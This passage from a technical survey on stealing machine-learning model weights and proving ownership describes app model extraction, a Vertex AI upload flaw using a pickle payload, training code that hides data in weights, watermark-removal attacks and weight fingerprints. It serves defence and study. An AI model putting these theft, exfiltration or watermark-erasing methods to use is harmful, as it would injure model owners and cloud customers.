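| Nayan and colleagues (2024) | About 210,000 | 49% of about 16,500 models, or 34% without duplicates | None of 10 |
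| Huang and colleagues (2025) | 403 with TensorFlow Lite models | 1,345 of 1,366 models (98%) | 19 of 21 |

The 98% probably exaggerates the problem, because Huang and colleagues searched for files that follow TensorFlow Lite's naming patterns, and developers who encrypt a model may well rename it too. Even among ordinary apps, *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that 24 of 100 followed no clear naming convention. The 2024 figures come from a much larger and more varied collection, and by those figures an attacker could still copy about half of the models just by unpacking the apps.

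The results in the last column differ because the three groups ran into different obstacles. Nayan and colleagues used ModelXtractor and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps could not run with the instrumentation tool, and others would not start the model without a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. A thief who wants one model can open the required bank account, but these obstacles slow the theft of models from thousands of apps.

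ModelXtractor's method alone recovered 7 of the 21 encrypted models in the 2025 study. Some copies lacked the input and output descriptions that the model needs to run. Huang and colleagues raised the total to 19 by also recording the data the app exchanged with the model and filling in the missing descriptions.

Another tool, DeMistify, extracts a model and writes scripts that reuse it, so the thief does not have to work out how to run it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this worked for 1,250 of 1,511 top apps. In a 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues still consider extraction difficult when developers use their own encryption methods and model formats. Encryption is therefore worth using, especially since decryption adds little delay. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds. But an owner should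 not assume that a determined thief can only query a model in an app.

The *Mind Your Weight(s)* researchers told 12 major vendors that their apps leaked models, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

### Protected hardware on phones

Phones also have protected areas called trusted execution environments, and a model that stays inside one is much harder to copy from memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes running language models in TrustZone, the version on Arm chips, because a user who removes a phone's built-in restrictions could otherwise read the weights. But Nayan and colleagues note that these areas usually have little memory and run models slowly. More than half of the machine-learning apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* used the phone's GPU, which software inside the protected area cannot easily use.

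Some designs therefore keep only the most sensitive layers inside the protected area and disguise the weights of the rest, which run on the GPU. Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes ArrowMatch, an attack on this approach that compares the disguised weights of a private language model with those of public models. If the private model was fine-tuned from a public one, its weights have usually changed only slightly, so the attacker can find the public weights that point in the most similar direction and use them to work out how to undo the disguise.

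### What a thief gets from an app

A thief who extracts a model from an app gets its architecture and its weights, often at reduced precision. The training data usually stays with the developer because the app doesn't need it. In the threat model of *THEMIS*, an app store unpacks apps and reads their models with the developer's permission, but it also has no access to the training data.

Huang and colleagues wanted to let app stores add watermarks to models in finished apps, which required suitable inputs. If an app included a list of labels, such as types of skin cancer, the researchers could search the internet for matching images. Otherwise, they generated artificial ones. A thief could gather surrogate data in the same way.

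A thief can also change the weights. TensorFlow Lite files are read-only, and the format does not support further training. But Google publishes a description of the format, and Huang and colleagues used it to rebuild models as files they could edit. For models under 30 megabytes, this took less than 20 seconds on average. They then put altered models back into 327 of the 403 apps, which still worked. So any proof of ownership for a model in an app has to survive deliberate changes to the weights.

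### A flaw in the Vertex AI upload library

An attacker can also steal a model while a developer is uploading it to a cloud service. Google's SDK for Vertex AI is a Python library that customers use to upload and deploy models. *Pickle in the Middle*, which comes from the same Unit 42 team as *ModeLeak*, describes a flaw in the SDK that let an outsider receive another customer's model without breaking into that customer's account.

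The library first copies a model into a temporary storage bucket, and Vertex AI collects it from there. If the customer did not choose a bucket, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region, such as "my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1", and created a bucket with that name if none existed. But bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, and the library did not check who owned an existing bucket.

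An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first in their own account and let any Google Cloud user write to it. The library would then send the victim's model there. The attack worked only if the victim had not already created the default bucket in that region and did not specify a different one.

Unit 42 also used the flaw to replace the model. Whenever a file arrived, a small program in the attacker's account downloaded the original and put a malicious file in its place. In a recorded test, the replacement was ready 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Vertex AI read it a second later. The window of about 2.5 seconds was too short for a person to make the swap by hand. An attacker who only wanted the weights would not need to make the swap, because the upload had already put a copy in their bucket. If they left the file alone, the victim's deployment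 would work normally, with no sign of the theft.

The malicious file used *pickle*, a standard Python tool for saving objects, including models, to files. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs when it loads the file. When the victim deployed the replaced model, the serving software loaded the file and ran the attacker's code, which sent the attacker the credentials of a Google service account.

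In their test environment, the researchers used these credentials to access the files of other deployed models, including a complete TensorFlow model with its trained weights. They could also see the names of the victim's database tables and who had access to them, though Unit 42 does not report reading the records. So a successful attacker would have had white-box access to several models but not necessarily any training data.

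Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. On 31 March, Google added a random string to the default bucket name so attackers could no longer predict it. On 15 April, it added a check that the bucket belongs to the customer. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Google had already fixed a similar mistake in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), a database entry from 20 February, describes predictable bucket names in versions from 1.21.0 until the fix in 1.133.0. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), a remote attacker could have created buckets with those names in advance and used them to steal or tamper with other customers' models. Unit 42 found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0,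 so the earlier fix had left another function open to the same kind of attack. Customers can avoid it by creating their own bucket and specifying it in every upload.

### Training code that hides data in the weights

A thief who gets only the weights normally lacks the training data, but a dishonest supplier of training code can hide that data in the weights. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) designed this attack in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, and Zhang and colleagues mention it in their work on cloud training. A company trains a model on private data with the supplier's code. The supplier cannot see the data or communicate with the code while it runs. The company tests the finished model, finds it accurate and releases it, and the supplier then extracts the hidden data from the weights.

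The simplest method hides data in the least significant digits of each weight. A computer typically stores a weight as 32 bits (ones and zeros), and the last bits affect its value only slightly. The malicious code trains the model normally, compresses and encrypts some of the training data, and writes the result over the last *b* bits of every weight. A model with ℓ weights can hold ℓ × *b* hidden bits. Even when *b* is 22, a weight of 0.8 stays between 0.75 and 1.

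Song and colleagues tried this on a model that sorts messages from online newsgroups into 20 topics. The model had 2.6 million weights, and hiding data in 22 bits of each gave room for 57 million bits, enough for about 70% of the training set in compressed form. Anyone with the key could recover these messages without error. The model's accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for a normally trained version.

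Two other methods work during training, while the code adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. One adds a term to the error that shrinks as the weights correlate more closely with a list of secret numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The trained weights then contain a rough, rescaled copy of the photograph.

The other method hides one bit in the sign of each weight, with plus for 1 and minus for 0. It adds the penalty

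*P* = (λ/ℓ) × Σ max(0, −θᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where θᵢ is a weight, *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the secret bit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a weight with the right sign and grows as a weight moves further in the wrong direction. To someone reading the code, it could look like one of the ordinary terms that developers add to keep weights small.

An attacker who can only query a model can still recover data that malicious training code has hidden in it. Song and colleagues' code added artificial images to the training set of a model that classifies faces by gender, and chose their labels to encode secret data. By sending the same images to the finished model, they reconstructed 17 faces from the training set, although each answer revealed only one bit.

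Cutting off the network, as AWS Marketplace does for the algorithms it sells, would not stop these attacks because the data leave inside the model. But the supplier still has to get access to that model, for instance when the customer publishes it or puts it in an app. Anyone else who copies the weights needs to know how the supplier hid the data to recover them, and needs the key if the supplier encrypted them. A thief who recovers the data could undermine ownership tests such as dataset inference, if those tests rely on only the owner having the data. Quantizing the model to 8 bits per weight before releasing it would erase data hidden in the last bits of the weights, but most of the weights' signs would survive.

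## Watermarks in the weights and the changes that erase them

A thief who has copied a model from a hub, an app or a cloud bucket has white-box access to it and can rewrite any of its weights, including those that hold the owner's watermark. The thief wants to make the watermark unreadable while keeping the model accurate. We assume that a court or arbitrator has given the verifier white-box access to the suspect model.

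### Uchida's watermark

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues marked image classifiers. A layer in such a model consists of *filters*, small blocks of weights that each respond to one pattern in the image. The owner chooses a layer, a message of *T* bits and a secret matrix *X* of random numbers with one row for each bit. The scheme then works as follows:

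1. The owner averages the layer's filters, position by position, and lists the averages as a vector *w*.
2. For each bit *j*, the owner computes *y*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ). The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
3. During training, the owner adds a second term to the model's ordinary error *E*₀, so that the total is *E* = *E*₀ + λ*E*ᵣ, with *E*ᵣ = −Σⱼ [*b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ)]. This term is small when every *y*ⱼ is close to the owner's bit *b*ⱼ and large when it is not, so training pushes *w* towards the message. *X* never changes.
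4. To read the message, the verifier computes *w* from the suspect model. Bit *j* is 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

Suppose *w* has two entries, 3 and −2, and the rows of *X* are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The first row gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 4, so the first bit is 1. The second row gives (−1) × 3 + 1 × (−2) = −5, so the second bit is 0.

In the main experiment, the chosen layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each, so the vector *w* had 576 entries. Uchida and colleagues hid 256 bits in it while training the classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. The marked model misclassified 7.97% of the test images, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked one. A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and the added term only has to steer training towards one that also carries the message.

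Writing the message into a finished model was much less successful. When the researchers changed the trained weights directly, without training further on the images, they could embed all 256 bits correctly only by raising the test error to 10.57%.

They also tried simpler matrices that tied each bit to a single entry of *w* or to the difference between two entries. These visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, so a thief could have noticed that the layer was marked. A random *X*, which spreads each bit over all 576 entries, left the distribution almost unchanged.

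### How many bits have to match

An unmarked model also yields a string of bits, because every sum has a sign. The verifier has to ask how likely it is that so many of them match by chance. If each bit of an independent model matches with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the chance of matching at least 60 bits of a 64-bit message is

*P* = (1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

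The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four bits wrong. A verifier who checked a million independent models would have about a 4 in 100 million chance of at least one false match.

A lower threshold tolerates more damage to the mark but gives weaker evidence. *HDMark* (2026) requires 45 of 64 bits to match, which would happen with an unmarked model a little less than once in a thousand tries. The calculation also assumes that the owner fixed *X* and the message before seeing the suspect model. This assumption matters because a claimant can fit a key to a model afterwards, as Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) show in *MeMark*.

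### Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

A thief may fine-tune a stolen model simply to adapt it to another task. Uchida and colleagues tested whether a watermark survives fine-tuning on a large dataset. In one test, the owner and then the thief trained the model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In another, the owner trained it on about 3,000 Caltech-101 photographs, and the thief then fine-tuned it on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The verifier read all 256 bits of the watermark correctly both times.

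The evidence for language models is thinner. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid 128 bits in one layer of a language model to record when and where the owner had stored that copy. An error-correcting code added spare bits so the verifier could repair some errors. The thief's fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers damaged less than 3% of the stored bits, and the verifier recovered the whole message. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU.

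However, 1.2 million tokens is very little training. Elsewhere in the study, Brown and colleagues describe a thief who compresses a model to about 1.15 bits per weight to smuggle it out of a data centre, then repairs it by training on a billion tokens. A repaired model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. Brown and colleagues tested the watermark only against the short fine-tuning, although an owner would most want it to survive compression and repair. They also say that they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

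*Pruning* sets the smallest weights to zero, which a thief can do without any data. Uchida and colleagues removed 65% of the weights in the marked layer without bit errors. At 80%, the verifier misread 2 of the 256 bits. Small weights contribute little to the sums that determine the bits, so removing them rarely changes a sum's sign. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, later researchers strengthened marks against pruning with constant-weight codes, in which every message contains the same number of ones.

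Quantization also requires no data. A mark spread over hundreds of weights can withstand it because the rounding errors largely cancel out. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduced three marked language models from 16 bits per weight to 8 and to 4 in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*. They detected the mark every time, except in the smallest model, Gemma-2B. In a version of the scheme that gives each customer a different mark, the detection rate for Gemma-2B fell to 84% at 4 bits.

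Guo and colleagues also pruned their models and still detected nearly every watermark after removing 10% of the weights. Pruning more than 30% made detection worse, but it also made the models less accurate, and a thief gains little by removing a watermark from a model that no longer works well.

### Merging

*Merging* combines the weights of several models that come from the same original, for instance by averaging them. A thief can do this without a GPU or training data. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, He and Li, 2024) tested two protections for language models against several merging methods. Merging erased a watermark that the owner had added while quantizing the weights, but a kind of trigger set, made up of trained answers to secret inputs, survived.

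Averaging a marked model's weights with an unmarked model's can flip bits of Uchida's mark. The verifier computes *Xw* and reads each bit from the sign of a sum, and averaging two models also averages their sums. If a sum is 5 in the marked model and −3 in the unmarked one, the merged model's sum is 1, and the bit survives. If the unmarked model's sum is −7, the merged model's sum is −1, and the bit flips. Merging fine-tuned versions of the marked model with one another does little damage to the mark, because they usually carry it too. A thief has a better chance of erasing it by merging the model with an unmarked ancestor, if the owner has published one.

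*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) uses merging with the unmarked base model as its test case. The owner repeatedly performs this merge during training and adjusts the weights so that the mark survives. In most cases, the mark survived merging with the base less well than merging with other models. The mark appears in the model's generated text, so the method does not directly protect a message that a verifier reads from the weights.

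Customers who receive differently marked copies can also average them to blur the marks. Guo and colleagues simulated this with up to eight customers and no training data. With the best settings for Llama3-8B, they could still identify all eight customers from the averaged model. Identification became harder as the group grew, and other settings protected against fewer customers.

### Overwriting and retraining

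A thief who knows the method but not the owner's matrix *X* can choose a different matrix and train a second message into the same layer. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) tested this attack in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, assuming that the thief had the full CIFAR-10 training set. They embedded 256 bits in each of three layers of different sizes, then added new messages of various lengths. The table shows the share of the owner's bits that the verifier misread.

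| Length of the thief's message | *w* with 576 entries | *w* with 1,152 entries | *w* with 2,304 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 30.9% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41.0% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| 1,024 bits | 51.1% | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| 2,048 bits | 52.7% | 50.7% | 35.5% |

An error rate near 50% means the mark is gone, since an unmarked model would do as well. An error rate of 35.5% still leaves 165 of the 256 bits correct, which would happen by chance only about twice in a million tries. A thief who wants to erase the mark therefore has to write a message that is long relative to the size of *w*. In the two larger layers, the model's test error stayed below 8% throughout, so the attack reduced accuracy very little.

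The owner can put the watermark in a large layer and keep the layer's location secret, but the thief can overwrite many layers. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes another defence, an extra training term designed to make overwriting badly damage the model.

These results apply to a thief who has all of the owner's training data. A thief who has only the weights would have to use surrogate data, and the experiment does not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

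Nagai and colleagues also used the same data to distill the marked model into a new one that started from random weights. The verifier misread 54% of the bits, so the mark was gone, but the test error rose only from 8.05% to 8.40%.

### Changes that leave every output the same

All the changes above risk some accuracy, and several of them require data. A function-preserving change avoids both problems. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

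*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(3*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y*₁ = 5*h*₁ − *h*₂, *y*₂ = *h*₁ − 3*h*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units give 3 and 2, and the outputs are 13 and −3.

The thief can swap the two hidden units without changing the model's outputs, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. Each output is a sum over the hidden units, so the order of the units does not matter.

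The thief can also multiply all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number *c* and divide its outgoing weights by *c*. Since ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*, the unit's value becomes *c* times as large, and the change to the outgoing weights cancels this exactly. With *c* = 6, the first unit becomes ReLU(6*x*₁ + 12*x*₂), and its outgoing weights become 5/6 and 1/6.

Uchida's scheme can be applied to this network by treating the incoming weights of each unit or output as one filter. Averaging the first layer over the two hidden units gives *w* = (2, 0.5), and averaging the second layer over the two outputs gives *w* = (3, −2). With the matrix from the earlier example, whose rows are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), both layers carry the message 1, 0.

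| Version of the network | First layer: *w* and bits | Second layer: *w* and bits | Outputs for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0.5): 1, 0 | (3, −2): 1, 0 | 13, −3 |
| Hidden units swapped | (2, 0.5): 1, 0 | (−2, 3): 0, 1 | 13, −3 |
| First unit rescaled with *c* = 6 | (4.5, 5.5): 1, 1 | (0.5, −2): 0, 0 | 13, −3 |

Uchida and colleagues averaged the filters because they knew the filters' order was arbitrary. The average protects a mark when the thief reorders the marked layer's own filters. But reordering the previous layer's filters shuffles the entries of *w*, so the rows of *X* no longer match them. In a deep network, the thief can reorder the filters in every hidden layer without knowing which one holds the mark. Only a mark in the first layer is safe from reordering, because the thief cannot rearrange the input, and rescaling can damage even that mark.

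*Find the Lady* (2023) confirms the effect on trained networks, where reordering the neurons made Uchida's mark unreadable without affecting performance. Even in a layer with only 64 units, the thief can choose from 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, orders.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow further changes. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) lists reordering at four or more places in the network, rescaling around certain layers, and a change to the *attention* mechanism, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others. Attention uses a weight matrix *W*_Q for queries and another, *W*_K, for keys, but the result depends only on their product *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ (the superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped). For any invertible matrix *P*, the thief can replace *W*_Q with *W*_Q*P* and *W*_K with *W*_K(*P*ᵀ)⁻¹, because *P* and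 its inverse cancel in the product. Only some choices of *P* work in models that encode word positions by rotation.

Brown and colleagues tried using such changes to prevent theft. A server would rewrite its weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. But an attacker can undo much of the rewriting by using the unchanged product. In a test on one layer, the researchers recovered useful weights with a few dozen training steps, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

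### Dummy neurons

Uchida and colleagues warned in 2017 that a thief might change a network's structure without changing what it computes. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack, which needs no data, training or knowledge of the watermark. The thief adds *dummy neurons*, extra units that together leave every output unchanged.

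The simplest dummy has only zeros as its incoming or outgoing weights, but a verifier can easily find and delete it. Yan and colleagues therefore designed two less obvious kinds:

- A *clique* is a group of new units with identical incoming weights, whose outgoing weights add up to zero. The units' contributions cancel each other out.
- A *split* replaces one real unit with several that share its incoming weights, and whose outgoing weights add up to the original ones.

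In the small network above, the thief could split the first hidden unit, whose outgoing weights are 5 and 1, into two units with outgoing weights of 7 and −3 and of −2 and 4. The outputs would stay the same, but *w* for the second layer would become (2, 1, −2). This has three entries and *X* has only two columns, so the verifier cannot multiply them. The thief could then rescale the units and shuffle them among the real ones to hide the pattern.

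Yan and colleagues attacked nine published watermarking schemes, including Uchida's, by adding dummy neurons to the marked networks. Some of the schemes hide the message in the weights, some in the signals inside the network, and some in special layers that need a secret key. The added neurons changed the layer sizes, which stopped most of the verification programs from working. The researchers then had the verifier delete the units with the smallest weights until the layers were the right size. Even with this repair, adding less than 5% dummy neurons was enough for the mark to count as removed in most of the schemes. The image classifier with Uchida's mark was 91.55% accurate both before and after the attack.

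A better-informed verifier can remove the dummy neurons. Units from the same clique or split have proportional incoming weights, at least in the first layer that the thief altered. The verifier can merge these units, delete any whose outgoing weights cancel, and move on to the next layer. Yan and colleagues found that this removed the dummy neurons but restored none of the nine marks, because the verifier still did not know how the thief had rescaled the remaining units. They concluded that recovering the mark required the original marked model.

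### Putting the neurons back in order

Several repairs use the original model, which the owner normally keeps. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, proposed returning the neurons to the order they had when the owner added the mark. *Find the Lady* later did the same after a reordering attack, and the verifier could then read Uchida's message again.

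*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the repair to dummy neurons in networks with branches. Its tool, CANON, runs test inputs through the suspect model and groups the units that always respond in proportion to one another. It merges the units in each group, or deletes them if they cancel out, and adjusts every later layer that uses their values. A branched network needs this last step because one unit may feed several layers, and a dummy has to be harmless in all of them. The verifier then matches the cleaned-up units to those of the original model, allowing for changes of order and scale.

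Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on the same nine schemes in four network designs. The attacks added about 20% dummy channels to each layer, and a stronger version combined several kinds of dummy channel. With the original model for reference, the verifier recovered every watermark as fully as before the attack. The repair usually took about ten seconds and left unattacked models unchanged.

The paper describes CANON as working without the original model, but its results do not support this for most of the marks. It reports a fallback score for cases where the comparison with the original is unavailable or fails. For Uchida's mark, that score was 43% to 60% of the bits, about what chance would give. Only one of the nine schemes scored well, at 90% to 99%, and it reads the message with a small trained network instead of a fixed matrix. These results largely agree with Yan and colleagues'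 finding that the verifier needs the original.

All these tests used MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. CANON also cannot carry its corrections through attention layers, so it is largely unusable on language models. An owner who must produce the original model anyway can compare its weights directly with the suspect model's, without a watermark.

### Marks made from invariants

Owners can also use function-preserving changes to add the mark. In the small network above, an owner could give one customer the original order of the hidden units and another customer the swapped order. The two copies would behave identically, but the owner could tell from the order which customer's copy had leaked. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* applies this idea by reordering units, rescaling weights and changing the attention matrices. The owner can add such a mark without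 further training the model or reducing its accuracy.

But the thief can make the same kinds of changes. According to the paper, a thief who makes only one kind leaves the mark intact in the others. A thief who knows the method, however, has little reason to stop at one kind. Guo and colleagues consider such an identity mark easy to erase.

Their own scheme ties the mark to something that the thief cannot change without changing the model's behaviour. They compute a matrix *A* for a secret selection of tokens from the query-key product, which stays the same when the thief inserts *P* and its inverse. They then choose new values for some entries of the *embedding layer*, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, so that *AM*ᵀ = 0, where *M* contains the changed rows of the table with the entries within each row secretly shuffled. These shufflings are the owner's key. To limit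 the effect on the model, they scale the new values before writing them into the table.

After an attack, *AM*ᵀ may no longer be exactly zero, so the verifier compares the result for the true key with the results for random shufflings. The scheme marks 50 positions, and in the main setting the verifier accepts the mark if the true key ranks among the best 20% at 30 or more of them.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned marked versions of Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B on sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 text entries. Afterwards, about 80% of the positions still ranked in the top fifth, except in Gemma-2B, where 70% did. From the 80% figure they calculated a detection rate of 99.96% and a 0.007% chance of matching a wrong key among 100,000 customers. The calculation treats the positions as independent, but the same fine-tuning affects all of them, so the true detection rate could be lower. A thief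 who adds a second mark has to guess where to put it, and they argue that the new mark would barely disturb the first.

Even this scheme needs part of the original model. If the thief reorders the columns of the embedding layer, the verifier has to match them to the owner's original embeddings before computing *AM*ᵀ.

*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* places the mark in certain frequency components of the filters. These components stay stable during training and change predictably when a thief rescales or reorders the weights. The verifier detected every mark after the filters in the marked part of the network were randomly reordered. For a single layer, however, this reordering would not change Uchida's average either. Reordering the filters of the layer before it would be a harder test.

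*HDMark* applies realignment to hyperdimensional computing, a lightweight kind of model. An *encoder* turns each input into a very long vector, and the model picks the class whose stored vector is most similar. A thief can reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs, but has to do the same in the encoder or the model stops working. The verifier can therefore use the encoder to undo the change. For one of the three model types tested, this restored detection to 100%, even after the thief had also fine-tuned with 10% of the training data. In the other two, some coordinates had the same value for every test input, so the verifier could not tell them apart. The verifier still recovered 74% to 84% of the message from the coordinates it could realign, enough to reach the 45-bit threshold in 95% of trials for one type and 79% for the other.

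## Comparing the weights of two models

An owner who never embedded a watermark can still compare the source model's weights with the suspect model's, provided the verifier can read both. For openly released language models, this requires no court order because anyone can download the weights. The verifier then tests statistically whether the two sets of weights are more alike than independent training would make them.

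### Why direct comparison fails

Training starts from random weights, so two developers who work separately almost never arrive at similar numbers in the same positions. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. A verifier can measure the difference with *cosine similarity*, which treats each model's weights as one long list. For lists *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

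where ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in *a*. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional. It is close to 0 if they are unrelated and their positive and negative numbers roughly balance.

Comparing weights works well on models that nobody has disguised. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from seven families and reported an average cosine similarity of 0.906 for related pairs and 0.034 for unrelated ones.

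But a thief can defeat the measure by reordering the hidden units. In the small network from the discussion of watermarks, the two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), which make the list 1, 2, 3, −1. Swapping the units gives 3, −1, 1, 2. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 2/15, or about 0.13, although the two networks give identical outputs. A verifier therefore needs *invariants*, quantities that stay the same under changes that preserve the network's function.

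### Two invariants

The first invariant is a matrix's list of *singular values*, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values of a matrix *M* are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *M*ᵀ*M*. (A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix *A* if *Av* = λ*v* for some nonzero vector *v*.) If *M* is the matrix of incoming weights above, with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), then *M*ᵀ*M* has rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5). Its eigenvalues are about 10.19 and 4.81, so the singular values of *M* are about 3.19 and 2.19.

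Each entry of *M*ᵀ*M* is a sum over the rows of *M*, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In symbols, reordering the rows replaces *M* with *PM*, where *P* is a permutation matrix. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity,

(*PM*)ᵀ(*PM*) = *M*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*PM* = *M*ᵀ*M*.

The same argument with *MM*ᵀ covers the columns. The thief can therefore shuffle both rows and columns without changing a single singular value.

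The second invariant is the product *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ of the query and key matrices. As with watermarks, a thief can replace *W*_Q with *W*_Q*C* and *W*_K with *W*_K(*C*ᵀ)⁻¹. This changes the singular values of both matrices, but *C* and its inverse cancel in the product.

A thief can also combine the two tricks by reordering the coordinates used throughout the model. The product then becomes *PW*_Q*W*_Kᵀ*P*ᵀ, which is the original product with its rows and columns reordered, so neither change alters its singular values.

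### SELF

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, turned these invariants into a fingerprint. They also use the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix *X* = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. After both changes, *X* becomes *C*ᵀ*X*(*C*ᵀ)⁻¹. If *Xv* = λ*v*, then the new matrix multiplies the vector *C*ᵀ*v* by the same λ, so the eigenvalues stay the same too. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Take the query and key matrices from each of the model's first eight layers.
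2. For each layer, compute the singular values of *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K, and keep the 256 largest of each.
3. Scale each list of 256 numbers so that its squares add up to 1. This leaves only the shape of the list.
4. Stack the 16 lists into a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers.
5. Add up the absolute differences between the two models' fingerprints. A total below 24 counts as evidence that one model comes from the other.

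The comparison depends heavily on which layers and matrices are used. With the first eight layers, the closest unrelated model was 11.3 further away than the most distant related one. With the last eight layers, some unrelated models were closer than related ones. The same happened with the other two attention matrices, which determine what information a layer passes on.

Zhang and colleagues tested both rewritings on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. Reordering its coordinates changed the query weights by a total of 2.7 million and the fingerprint by 0.0049. Applying random invertible matrices to the first eight layers changed the query weights by 4.8 million and the fingerprint by 0.0259. Rounding caused these small shifts in the fingerprint, which would not have changed in exact arithmetic.

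Real derived models were further from the original Llama2-7B, but most were well below the threshold. The chat version was 0.8 away. CodeLlama and Llemma, made by training Llama2-7B on at least 500 billion more tokens of code and mathematics, were both about 12.7 away. A version pruned to 1.3 billion weights came closest to the threshold, at 23.3. The nearest independent model, Mistral-7B, was 34.5 away.

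The researchers also tested the method against a thief who knows how it works and trains the model specifically to change its fingerprint. The distance from Llama2-7B stayed under 17 even when the model had become much worse at predicting text. An attempt to imitate the fingerprint of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B ruined the model and still left it far closer to Llama2-7B (a distance of 6.1) than to Qwen2.5-7B (52.7).

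On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF classified 99.6% of comparisons correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 because accuracy on this same collection peaked there, which slightly inflates the result. Still, any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. The main failure was a merged model containing only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. For merged models, *modelDNA* (2026) proposes sampling weights from the merged model and its possible parents, then calculating which mixture of the parents best reproduces the merged weights.

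SELF also matched three DeepSeek models to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights they were built on, at distances below 5. DeepSeek had trained the three models on the outputs of its larger model R1, but the test detected the inherited weights, not this distillation.

The proofs don't cover one change that preserves the model's function. Just before the attention layer, most language models multiply each coordinate by a trained number γᵢ. A thief can double γᵢ and halve the weights that next multiply that coordinate without changing the outputs. But this changes the product *W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ and usually its singular values. A verifier could undo this by multiplying each row of *W*_Q and *W*_K by its γᵢ before computing the fingerprint, but SELF's procedure doesn't include this step.

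### Comparing internal activity

Weight matrices of different sizes are awkward to compare, and a thief can add or remove layers. Some methods therefore run both models on the same texts and compare their activations. The verifier still needs white-box access to record these.

REEF, a method from 2024, records the signals that a set of inputs, typically 200 questions, produces at one layer. For each model it makes a 200 × 200 table that shows how similar the signals for each pair of questions are. After centring the tables *K* and *L* around zero, REEF computes

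CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

which is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Reordering a model's coordinates does not change its table, and the two models can have different numbers of coordinates. REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

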